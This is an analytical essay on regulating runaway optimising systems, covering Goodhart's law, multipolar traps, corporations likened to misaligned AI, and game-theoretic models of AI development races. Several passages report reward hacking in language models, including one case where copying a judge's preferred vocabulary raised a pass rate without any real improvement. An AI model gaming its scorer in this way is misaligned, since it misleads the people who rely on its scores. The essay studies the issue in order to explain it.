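# Top-down regulation of runaway optimising systems: the case for it, the objections and the evidence

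## Runaway optimising systems and regulation from above

Top-down regulation of runaway optimising systems means using binding public rules to restrain systems that pursue a measurable target to the point of doing harm. An *optimising system* is an institution, market or machine in which pressure to raise some measurable quantity shapes behaviour, such as a company whose managers must raise profits or a school whose funding depends on exam results. The idea of regulating these systems from above draws on economics, machine learning and the politics of regulation, and people have applied it to factories, banks, social media companies and the developers of artificial intelligence.

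The measurable quantity is usually a *proxy*, a stand-in for something harder to measure. YouTube has used several. Its search and suggestion software once favoured videos that drew clicks, which rewarded lurid thumbnails. In 2012 the company switched to watch time, the total time viewers spend watching. Its reasoning, given in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, was that people who watch more are probably happier with what they have found. Watch time was thus a proxy for viewer satisfaction, though the company also mentioned revenue as a goal.

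*YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that critics inside and outside the company said its focus on watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. By then YouTube had added a measure called "quality watch time", but had not settled how it worked. Audience feedback does not easily solve the problem either, because people who watch extreme videos tend to like them. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, pointed to a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, whose five latest videos had over thirty times as many likes as dislikes.

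An optimising system is a *runaway* when it keeps pushing its target up after this has begun to do harm, and nothing inside it can stop it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them, and argues that this needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A system that measures only minutes watched cannot detect viewers' distress, so nothing prompts it to correct itself. YouTube is a borderline case. Its managers heard the complaints and changed their measures, and YouTube now lists "long-term viewer satisfaction" among the aims of its recommendations. But the business still did best, as Bergen and Shaw noted, when as many people as possible spent as long as possible on the site.

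### Goodhart's law and its strong version

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in the context of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave *Goodhart's law* its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has proposed a *strong version of Goodhart's law*. He claims that optimising a proxy hard enough makes the real goal worse, rather than just failing to improve it.

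His model for this is overfitting, a common problem in machine learning. Suppose an engineer wants a program that labels new photographs correctly. Those photographs do not exist yet, so she repeatedly adjusts the program to reduce its errors on a fixed collection. At first it improves on both the collection and new photographs, because the two resemble each other. Once it has learned what they have in common, its accuracy on new photographs levels off. If she continues, the program starts to fit accidents of the collection, such as a mislabelled cat or a quirk of the lighting, and its accuracy on new photographs falls while its score on the collection keeps rising.

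Sohl-Dickstein illustrates one cause of this with a toy experiment. He fits three models to the same ten points on a graph. Each model is a formula that turns an input *x* into an output *y*, and the models differ in how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the formula has.

- The model with 4 parameters is too weak to pass through all ten points. It draws a smooth curve near them.
- The model with 10 parameters is just strong enough to hit every point, and it manages this only by behaving wildly elsewhere. Its prediction for a new *x* would be very poor.
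- The model with 10,000 parameters hits every point and stays smooth in between.

In the middle case, the model has 10 parameters, and ten equations in ten unknowns generally have one solution. That leaves no room to adjust the curve so that it is sensible between the points. With 10,000 parameters, countless curves fit perfectly, and the fitting method produces a smooth one.

The damage in this example peaks at intermediate model sizes, which fits poorly with the claim that more optimising power always means more harm. In the photograph example, the rise and fall comes from the length of training instead. Sohl-Dickstein offers the extension to society as an analogy and calls his examples "possibly facile". In one, standardised tests lead schools to teach the test. In another, cash bonuses per publication fill journals with trivial or wrong results. He also carries over remedies from machine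 learning, but warns that blindly making institutions better at pursuing misaligned goals would be a terrible idea.

Mathematicians have since worked out when the strong version holds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the gap between measure and goal. To optimise is to keep only the options with the highest M, and to be ever more selective about it. What happens to G depends on how often very large gaps occur:

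- If the goal has an upper limit and the gap follows an exponential distribution, G rises and then stays flat. Further optimisation is useless but harmless, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak version of the law.
- If the goal and the gap both follow the normal bell curve, the correlation between M and G among the surviving options fades, but extremely slowly.
- If the gap follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that freak errors are commoner than truly excellent options, the correlation among the top scorers turns negative. This is the strong version, because the options with the best scores are then mostly the ones with the biggest errors.

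Their rule of thumb is that when the gap between measure and goal has thick tails, picking anything more exclusive than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive, even if measure and goal correlate at 0.99. Picking the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assumed that the gap between the measure and the goal is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. In the case they call benign, goal and gap both follow bell curves and the goal varies more. The measure then gradually stops being informative, but the goal keeps rising. They also built an example in which large gaps go with small values of the goal, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. The strong version of the law therefore holds only under certain conditions. Whether it applies to, say, exam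 results or quarterly profits depends on the tails of the gap's distribution, which hardly anyone has measured.

Language models offer something closer to a test. Developers often train them to score highly on a program that stands in for human judgement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the usual course of this training. Higher scores go with better answers early on, but strong optimisation pushes the model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the scoring program's own training data, and superficial features dominate the scores of those answers. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied a simpler method, in which the model drafts several answers and the one with the highest score is selected. They proved that, under stated conditions, true quality either moves in one direction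 as the number of drafts grows or changes direction exactly once. Quality can therefore rise and then fall, as they observed in practice, but it can also improve steadily.

Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make true performance worse. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a scorer that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting for high scores does no damage, however strong the selection. Wahi also reports a real case in which the proxy score rose but performance on the task did not. A change to a model's instructions copied the vocabulary that the automated judge preferred, and this raised the model's pass rate on one criterion from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The model became no more precise at finding defects, which was its job.

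*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI that pursues almost any fixed, outcome-based proxy ends in catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Under the same conditions, the right limit on capability gives good results. This differs from the case of the smooth 10,000-parameter curve, where the model has power to spare once it has fitted its ten points. Marklund and colleagues assume an agent that uses all its power to search for the highest-scoring outcome, however strange.

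The fact that a system optimises a proxy does little on its own to justify regulating it. The case for regulation also needs evidence that the particular system has passed its peak or soon will.

### One bad target, or many competitors

The problems so far have come from a single agent with a bad target. Its owner can in principle correct the target, and often has reason to, since a firm gains nothing from software that passes tests without working. A *multipolar trap* is harder to escape. The term comes from Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) and describes a competition in which each party must sacrifice something they all value or lose to those that sacrifice it. No participant wants the result, but none can prevent it alone.

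*Moloch Hasn't Won*, by Zvi, summarises one of Alexander's cases, in which fishermen would all gain from using filters but cannot punish those who don't. To illustrate with invented numbers, two fish farms share a lake, and each earns 10 when the water is clean. A filter costs a farm 4. A farm without a filter releases waste that costs each of the two farms 3.

| | Farm B filters | Farm B does not filter |
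|---|---|---|
| **Farm A filters** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 3, B gets 7 |
| **Farm A does not filter** | A gets 7, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Whatever B does, A earns 1 more by switching its filter off, and the same goes for B. Even if both owners understand the table perfectly, they both switch off and earn 4 instead of the 6 they could have had with both filters on.

The cause is an *externality*, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who had no part in deciding on it. A farm that drops its filter saves 4 and causes 6 in damage, but the neighbour bears 3 of that. Anyone who swims in the lake is also harmed, but the table leaves that out.

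Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, finds the same structure in a model of investment in AI. In the model, AI agents divert some computing capacity from useful work to apparent achievements, and the more they divert in total, the more likely a loss that hits every firm becomes. Market prices limit this diversion somewhat, because the marginal value of useful AI work rises as it becomes scarcer. But each investor treats the shared risk as fixed, and in the one-sector version of the model, firms can install more AI capacity than is good for people.

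Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and that 95 per cent would be enough to change the outcome. It would not be enough in the lake example. If being 5 per cent less selfish means that a farmer counts a twentieth of her neighbour's loss as her own, dropping the filter still looks profitable to her. She would keep it only if she counted more than a third of that loss. Nintil would be right, though, if the filter cost 3.1 instead of 4. Neighbours who deal with each other for years can also retaliate, which helps much more when there are two of them than when there are a thousand.

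### Rules from outside

*Top-down regulation* consists of binding rules that a public authority sets and enforces from outside the activity it governs. On the lake, the authority could order both farms to filter. It could also charge 3 for unfiltered waste, the amount of the neighbour's loss, after which each farm would filter out of self-interest. The main instruments are these:

| Instrument | What the authority does | Example |
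|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets a requirement that every firm must meet | The EU's Digital Services Act makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks of their designs |
| Tax | Puts a price on each unit of harm | Sweden has taxed carbon dioxide from fuels since 1991 |
| Tradable cap | Fixes the total and lets firms trade permits within it | The United States capped sulphur dioxide from power stations from 1995 |
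| Licensing | Forbids an activity until it has given approval | A new medicine needs approval before sale in the United States |
| Ban | Forbids an activity outright | The United States ended the sale of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996 |
| Disclosure duty | Makes firms publish information | American factories must report the toxic chemicals they release |
| Break-up | Splits a firm into competing parts | A Supreme Court ruling of 1911 dissolved Standard Oil |

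These remedies are not interchangeable. Break-up suits a firm with too much power, but it can deepen a multipolar trap. For example, a single owner of both fish farms would install both filters, because she would bear all the damage to the fish. Taxes can also make things worse. In a two-sector version of Pinter's model, a small charge on AI capacity in one sector raises human welfare, but the same kind of charge in the other lowers it.

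The Digital Services Act comes closest to the case of watch time. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces it, provisionally found that TikTok's infinite scroll could push people into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the company might have to change its design or pay up to 6 per cent of its parent's global turnover. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In November the Commission announced a further provisional finding, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, about "rabbit holes", in which a user who lingers on videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, traces the charge to two duties, to assess such risks and to mitigate them. The law lets TikTok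 choose what its feed maximises, but obliges the company to look for the harm, which a count of minutes would not reveal.

*Liability*, by contrast, is the duty to pay for harm after it has happened. A court usually imposes it when someone who was harmed sues. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child through addictive products, as Common Dreams reported in *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*. The judge let the verdict stand, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta has appealed, as the Associated Press reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). No official had to write a rule about feeds beforehand, but the award came years after the harm, and only because the young woman sued.

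Under *self-regulation*, firms write and enforce their own rules, as YouTube did with quality watch time. This can work when a single agent has a bad target. In the lake example, self-regulation is only a promise, and each farm gains 1 by breaking it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point with a scenario in which ordinary companies hand over one department after another to AI. Self-regulation fails there because no company can slow down alone without losing its place in the market.

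Few critics of regulation deny that externalities exist, but they doubt that a public authority will do better in practice. They question whether regulation reduces harm compared with what would have happened anyway, and whether firms capture the regulator so that its rules serve them instead of the public. They also question whether officials can keep pace with what they regulate, how much rules cost, including the loss of products that never appear, and whether rules hold across borders. On keeping pace, *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that government laboratories cannot afford to replicate the largest commercial models, and cannot properly evaluate them without the developers' data and training procedures. On borders, *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a scenario in which a country regulates its automated industries, and they stop trading with it or leave.

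## The case for regulation

The argument for regulating runaway optimising systems from above goes roughly like this:

1. Strong optimisers pursue proxies, and beyond some point this does harm.
2. The harm falls on outsiders, or on all the competitors together, so nobody who causes it bears the full cost.
3. No competitor can stop alone, because the others would carry on and take its place.
4. An authority outside the competition can change the payoffs for all the competitors at once.
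5. So it should.

An authority that can change everyone's payoffs may change them for the worse. Even a well-designed rule does some harm, if only by preventing the good that the forbidden activity would have done. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that regulation prevents more harm than it causes.

The premises also differ in importance. The owners of the two fish farms on the lake do not pursue a proxy. They want money and measure it correctly, but the externality and the competition are enough to leave them with 4 each instead of 6. A case for regulation that rests on proxies alone is weak, because an owner can usually correct a bad proxy.

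### Corporations as "slow AI"

Some of the argument's popular appeal comes from a comparison between corporations and the kind of AI that safety researchers fear. In 2017 Elon Musk gave the example of an AI assigned to pick strawberries, which might destroy civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) replied in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* that technology companies already behave this way. In his view, the strawberry-picker lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its present course is a good idea. The people who run corporations presumably have this ability, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. That is why, he wrote, "we expect the government to provide oversight in the form of regulation".

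Chiang's essay ends with a different remedy, calling on companies to wake up and rethink the way they practise capitalism. But if the market punishes insight, a company that wakes up by itself will lose ground to those that don't, so his diagnosis supports regulation better than it supports his appeal.

In the same month the novelist Charles Stross, in *Dude you broke the Future*, told a hackers' congress that artificial intelligence had arrived sometime between 1553 and 1844, in the form of "the very old, very slow AI's we call corporations". In 1844 a British law let anyone register a company for a fee. Stross compared companies to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips because making them is its only goal. He argued that a company's implicit goal is revenue, whatever it sells, because a company without money goes bust or a bigger one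 takes it over.

This argument from selection does not depend on any theory about how capitalism affects people's judgement. Even if every director has plenty of insight, most of the surviving companies will be those that put money first. But selection is weaker where there is less competition. Chiang worried most about Google, Facebook and Amazon because they had so few serious competitors, and a dominant company can show some restraint and still survive. If it harms people anyway, pressure from rivals does not explain why. A regulator would then have to justify intervening on the basis of the harm itself or the company's power.

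Two other writers generalised the comparison. In *WTF?* (2017), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly described financial markets as an AI that has already escaped its makers' control and pursues shareholder value at the expense of people. He argued that people chose that objective and can choose another. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell traced the problem to the practice, common to several disciplines, of building systems to maximise a fixed objective supplied from outside. Engineers design machines this way, and economists assume that firms maximise profit. One of his examples is software that selects posts to win clicks, which can show people what they like but can also change them so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain what people want and therefore let people correct them. Companies lack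 this built-in uncertainty, and a regulator with the power to overrule them is perhaps the nearest substitute.

Chiang also wrote that billionaires imagine a superintelligent machine would stop at nothing because that was their own attitude in business. Scott Alexander replied in 2018 in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He accepted the likeness between companies and such a machine, and extended it to evolution, which optimises for reproduction, and politics, which optimises for electability. The people at Facebook know that offline friendships matter, he observed, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He disagreed that this likeness makes fears about AI absurd. A fusion power station would resemble a star, he argued, but nobody concludes from this that fusion power stations will never be built.

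Chiang granted that fears of AI were probably genuine, but said they reflected technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue. Some of Alexander's readers were therefore too generous when they protested that Chiang's subject was capitalism and that he had left the danger of AI open. If a resemblance to corporations is no evidence against the danger of AI, as Alexander argued, then a resemblance to dangerous AI is no evidence against any particular corporation, and regulators have to look at what the corporation does.

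The comparison is also loose in several places. A reader in a MetaFilter discussion of Stross's talk, *Dude you broke the future* (2018), objected that a paperclip maximiser has an arbitrary goal unconnected to outside feedback, whereas companies adapt to customers, competitors and the rest of society. Companies also consist of people, who can refuse an order, leak a document or resign. And it's hard to say what single thing a company maximises. Stross first called Tesla a battery maximiser, then said that Musk's companies maximise the return to shareholders, and finally settled on revenue as the goal that all companies share. These goals can conflict, since a firm can raise its revenue by selling below cost while losing its shareholders money.

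The threat of losing customers protects some people better than others. Customers can stop buying from a company that sells them bad fish. People who swim in the lake but never buy fish have no purchases to stop, and neither do viewers of a free video site, because they don't pay for it.

If companies are nothing like misaligned AI, the premise about proxies becomes weaker for them, because people inside a company can notice a bad target and replace it. The premises about outsiders and about competitors who can't stop alone are unaffected. Two thoughtful fish farmers who fully understood their situation would still switch off their filters. The premise about an outside authority also survives and may even become stronger, since a court can fine a company, split it up or dissolve it, and nobody knows whether that would work on a superintelligent machine. The broad case against companies as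 such fails, but there is still a case for regulating particular activities in which the damage falls on others and competition rules out restraint.

### A coordinator above the competition

Alexander had argued for an outside authority in 2014, in *Meditations on Moloch*, the essay that gave the multipolar trap its name. From above, he wrote, anyone can see that all the competitors should stop at once, yet none of them can bring this about from inside without great risk to itself. He listed four things that keep such competitions from destroying everything people value:

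- Competitors sometimes have resources to spare, and can afford to be decent.
- Physical limits hold them back. Even a ruthless employer has to let workers sleep.
- Some competitions reward pleasing people. Companies need customers, and politicians need votes.
- Competitors can coordinate, usually through a government that enforces an agreement.

Alexander expected technology to weaken natural limits, for example by using machines that can run all night in place of workers who need sleep. That leaves coordination as the restraint people can deliberately strengthen.

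He was still uneasy about it, and described the political choice between liberty and authority as "a tradeoff between discoordination and tyranny". An authority that coordinates everything may turn out to be a tyranny like Stalin's, while a society with no authority can fall into any trap that competition produces. He also didn't think a government would be enough, since governments compete with one another too. He ultimately hoped that a superintelligent AI that shares human values would do the coordinating.

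A regulator is a far smaller thing, and the power it needs is sometimes easy to work out. On the lake, a farm gains 1 by switching off its filter. A fine slightly above 1 removes the temptation if the authority catches every offender. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed 10. The authority can therefore do with less surveillance if it raises fines, or with lower fines if it increases surveillance, but it needs a good deal of one or the other. This is far short of tyranny, but the worry about tyranny does grow when offences are harder to detect or the prize is larger, because a competitor who stands to gain a fortune will ignore a small fine.

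### Remedies from machine learning

Sohl-Dickstein models the strong version of Goodhart's law on overfitting in machine learning. The remedies he borrows for overfitting each have a counterpart in public policy, so together they amount to a rough theory of regulation.

The first approach is to use *better proxies*. In machine learning, engineers try to train a program on examples that closely resemble those it will process in use. Outside machine learning, this approach means changing laws, incentives and social norms so that they directly encourage what people want, which Sohl-Dickstein calls the standard approach. Under a carbon tax, for example, companies still pursue profit, but their profit falls when they do damage. The difficulty is that setting the tax requires knowing how large the damage is.

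*Penalties and friction* require less knowledge. Engineers commonly penalise a program for having large parameters, whatever it uses them for. According to Sohl-Dickstein, such a penalty needn't target the bad behaviour, and almost anything that discourages departures from the typical works well. His suggestions include a tiny charge for every email, a progressive income tax and a tax on each bit of information that a company stores about its users. If this carries over to society, a regulator can reduce harms that it has not foreseen. But a charge on every email would also apply to charities' newsletters. Engineers also find the right strength of penalty by training the program many times and comparing the results, which a government can't do with its economy.

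*Noise* makes a target harder to exploit. A teacher who sets tests on random days gives pupils less reason to cram. Sohl-Dickstein also proposes that stock exchanges delay each trade by a random time of around a second, so that traders gain little from being a few microseconds faster. Surprise inspections work the same way.

He considers *early stopping* the best protection against catastrophic overfitting. The engineer tracks the program's performance on examples it doesn't train on, and ends the training when that performance begins to fall, even if the program's score on the examples it trains on is still rising. The social counterparts he lists include antitrust cases that break up companies, press silence before elections and the suspension of trading in a volatile market.

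Early stopping requires a measure that the system is not optimising and somebody who can halt the system without losing anything by doing so. The engineer meets the second condition because she is not one of the programs in training, but a company in a competitive market does not, because it would lose customers to its rivals by stopping. Sohl-Dickstein's analogy connects with Alexander's argument here, since the remedy requires someone outside the competition. The first condition is also hard to maintain, because once officials act on a measure, companies have an incentive to optimise it and it becomes another proxy.

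*Capacity limits* keep a system too weak to overfit. Sohl-Dickstein suggests caps on campaign spending, on the number of people in a lobbying group and on the computing power used to train an AI. He also lists adding capacity as a remedy, because very large models overfit less than mid-sized ones. In society this could mean investing in clean-energy research, or making all information about everyone public, which he calls dystopian. A regulator can't choose between these remedies without knowing whether a system's capacity is below or above the level at which overfitting is worst.

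A further complication is that the authority that would apply Sohl-Dickstein's remedies is itself an optimising system. His list of proxies includes popular support, which stands in for a leader's readiness to serve the public.

### A race between safe and unsafe developers

The missing premise, that a rule prevents more harm than it causes, is easier to examine in a quantitative model. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race to dominate some field with AI. Han and colleagues had no good data on such races, so their model is useful for showing what follows from its assumptions.

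Two developers compete for a prize B, which takes W rounds of work to win. Each can follow safety precautions, at a cost of c per round, or ignore them. Ignoring them costs nothing and makes a developer s times as fast (s > 1), so it finishes in W/s rounds. The first to finish takes the prize, and they split it if they tie. A developer that has ignored precautions throughout suffers a disaster with probability p and loses everything. Each round brings in a small market income b, which the two share according to their speeds.

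In the short races that Han and colleagues examine first, the prize dwarfs the rest. With their figures (B = 10,000, W = 100, b = 4 and c = 1) it is worth 100 per round, against an income of 4 and a cost of 1. Those small amounts can therefore be left out. Take as the unit what a safe developer earns per round when it shares the prize with another safe developer, which is B/2W. The payoffs are then:

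| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer earns** | 1 | 0 |
| **Unsafe developer earns** | 2s(1−p) | s(1−p) |

When a safe developer races an unsafe one, the safe developer always finishes too late and gets nothing. The unsafe developer takes the whole prize, which accounts for the 2, and keeps it with probability 1−p. The factor s appears because the model's payoffs are earnings per round, and an unsafe developer collects the prize in fewer rounds.

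When are developers better off if all of them are safe? Each then earns 1, and if all are unsafe each earns s(1−p). Safety is better if s(1−p) < 1. Dividing by s gives 1−p < 1/s, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safe conduct spreads without help is a separate matter. In the model, developers tend to imitate those who earn more. Suppose that half are safe and half unsafe, and that each developer is equally likely to face either kind. A safe developer earns 1 or 0, an average of 1/2. An unsafe one earns 2s(1−p) or s(1−p), an average of 3s(1−p)/2. Safe developers are ahead only if 3s(1−p) < 1, or

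p > 1 − 1/(3s).

In a large population, this half-and-half comparison also determines which kind of conduct is more likely to take over when a single developer introduces it. If ignoring precautions makes developers 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. They divide races into three zones, and the table gives an example of each.

| Zone | Example | All safe: each earns | All unsafe: each earns | What spreads unaided | Effect of enforcing safety |
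|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, p below 0.33 | p = 0.1 | 1 | 1.35 | Unsafe conduct | Developers lose |
| Dilemma, p from 0.33 to 0.78 | p = 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | Unsafe conduct | Developers gain |
| High risk, p above 0.78 | p = 0.9 | 1 | 0.15 | Safe conduct | Little or none |

In the low-risk zone, sanctions do harm by making developers act safely. At p = 0.1, one unsafe developer in ten suffers a disaster, but the field reaches its prizes so much sooner that average earnings are 1.35, compared with 1 when a regulator forces everyone to be safe. When p is above 0.78, unsafe development is so dangerous to developers that they give it up on their own.

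The low-risk zone depends on the value of speed. Han and colleagues count earnings per round, so a prize that arrives one and a half times as fast is worth one and a half times as much. If the arrival date didn't affect the prize's value, two unsafe developers would share the same prize as two safe ones and run an added risk of losing it. Universal safety would then be better whenever the risk p was above zero, but it would spread unaided only when p was above 0.67. So a critic who says that safety rules stifle innovation has to show that the benefits are worth much more if they come early. That is plausible for a cure for cancer, but less so for a slightly better advertising system.

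The incentives also vary within the dilemma zone. Up to p = 0.67, an unsafe developer earns more than a safe one whatever its rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma like the one on the lake. Between 0.67 and 0.78, 2s(1−p) is less than 1, so a developer who is sure that its rival is safe does best to be safe as well. It cuts corners only because it suspects that its rival will. In this range an authority could end the race without fines by letting each side verify what the other is doing, and inspection is a lighter burden than punishment. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, rejects the usual picture of AI development as an arms race that nobody can leave.

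More competitors make the dilemma worse, because a larger field is more likely to include at least one reckless developer, who then wins. With N developers, the lower threshold stays the same and the upper one becomes 1 − 1/(N·H·s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. For two developers, N·H equals 3, which gives the earlier formula. For five developers and s = 1.5, the upper threshold is 0.94.

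In very long races the conclusion can reverse, because the income from each round matters more than the final prize and speed matters less. With b = 4, c = 1 and no detection of unsafe work, a safe developer among safe rivals earns 1 per round, while an unsafe developer among unsafe rivals earns 2(1−p). Universal safety is therefore better only above p = 0.5. But developers who start safely and then copy their rival's last move prevail over those who are always unsafe from p = 0.25 upwards. Between these two values, safe development prevails even though developers would earn more if they were all unsafe, and Han and colleagues recommend that policy encourage risk-taking there.

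### What the developers' payoff leaves out

"Good" in that sentence means good for developers, because welfare in the model is their average payoff and nobody else is included. Han and colleagues tried a version in which a disaster also destroys some or all of a safe rival's earnings. In a short race this doesn't change the thresholds, because a safe developer with an unsafe rival would earn nothing anyway. That version still leaves out people outside the race, who are the main reason anyone wants to regulate AI.

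It takes one more term to include them. Suppose that each disaster costs outsiders h times the winnings that the developer loses. If all developers are unsafe, the total per developer, counting outsiders, is s(1−p) − s·p·h. Universal safety is better when this is less than 1, which works out as

p > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h).

With s = 1.5, the lower threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.17 if outsiders lose as much as the developer (h = 1), and to 0.03 if they lose nine times as much. The upper threshold stays at 0.78, because developers who imitate the most profitable conduct ignore the harm to others. Harm to outsiders therefore widens the zone in which regulation helps, and all of the added range comes from the zone in which regulation is harmful. Outsiders may also benefit from the technology, and those benefits raise the lower threshold again, but never above 0.33.

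Under this model, safety rules can be excessive when the risk is small and confined to those who take it, but far too weak when developers judge the risk by their own losses.

### Sanctions for broken promises

To apply this, a regulator would have to know s and p, and for a new technology it usually doesn't. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, compared punishments with rewards. In their model, safe developers can slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities, but doing so also slows them down. A penalty that stops the offender altogether makes safety prevail throughout the dilemma zone. But penalties also suppress unsafe work in the low-risk zone, where it benefits the field. Rewards that help safe developers work faster avoid this problem in several of the cases they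 studied.

In a follow-up, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose a way around the missing knowledge. In their model, developers decide before a race whether to promise safe conduct, and the promise binds only if both sides make it. A developer that breaks it is penalised, either by its partner or by an institution such as the European Union. A developer that never promised faces no penalty for unsafe conduct.

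Developers willing to promise are safe with partners who also promise and unsafe with everyone else. They therefore earn 1 with each other and s(1−p) against a developer who refuses, which is also what two refusers earn from each other. Promising is the better strategy when 1 is greater than s(1−p), the same condition under which universal safety is better. Leaving aside the cost of making the agreement, developers therefore choose safety when it is better for them collectively, and no official has to estimate the risk. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares penalties for all unsafe conduct with penalties for broken promises. Both reduce unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone, but only the former over-regulate at low risk.

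The voluntary scheme still needs effective enforcement. Han and colleagues found that developers who promised safety and then ignored the promise survived when punishment was not very effective and substantially reduced the punisher's own payoff. A more basic limitation is that developers decide whether to promise based on their own earnings, without counting outsiders' losses. If outsiders lose as much as developers do in a disaster, then between p = 0.17 and p = 0.33 developers will serve their own interests by declining to promise, even though society as a whole would be better off with safe conduct. So although the voluntary scheme works well against the multipolar trap, it doesn't address this externality. Only a rule that binds developers who never agreed to it can do that.

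### Later models and an experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a version of the race online in pairs. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a one-in-five chance of ending it. The player in the lead at the end won 100 units. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development then had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and a winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

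The experimenters had predicted that a higher risk would make people more careful, but choices did not differ significantly between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. Further analysis found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so, and also when they had fallen behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and the patterns are associations in a short game for small stakes. Still, they fit the premise that competitors find it hard to stop alone. A fine works much like the private risk in this game, so if players hardly react when that risk rises by half, penalties may also have little effect. A regulator may achieve more by showing each competitor that the others are complying.

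*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has since tested language models on the same game. The main difference was that people's behaviour varied more than that of the leading models, which followed extreme policies.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model of companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people). Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety, and a catastrophe hits all of them, whoever causes it. As the number of companies grows, each devotes a larger share to speed, and the danger rises. Past a critical number, companies keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that they do so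 because a company that leaves the race would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

This is a stronger trap than the one on the lake, where each farm at least gained something from its own pollution. But the model also weakens the claim that no competitor can usefully slow down alone. If one company convincingly commits to working more slowly and safely, its rivals slow down too, and all of them may be better off. The difficulty is making the commitment convincing, and a law is one way to do that.

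Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also give a reason for caution about capacity limits. More resources per company always bring the technology sooner, but they make a catastrophe more likely only in a crowded field. When there are few companies, extra resources make it less likely, because each company has enough to put into safety as well as speed. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the danger in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is close to the opposite of ordinary competition policy. A public project that puts safety before speed could also help, by making private companies more careful.

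In all these races, the winner takes most or all of the prize. If the runner-up in a real market does nearly as well as the winner, competitors have less reason to cut corners. Regulation then has less to correct among them, though outsiders may need it as much as before. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) propose models in which regulators are players alongside companies and users.

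The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also explains why heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while investing billions in the technology. A company caught in a race can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone, because it would no longer have to rush to keep up with its rivals. But a company that hoped to write the rules in its own favour would also ask for regulation.

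## The objection that regulators are captured

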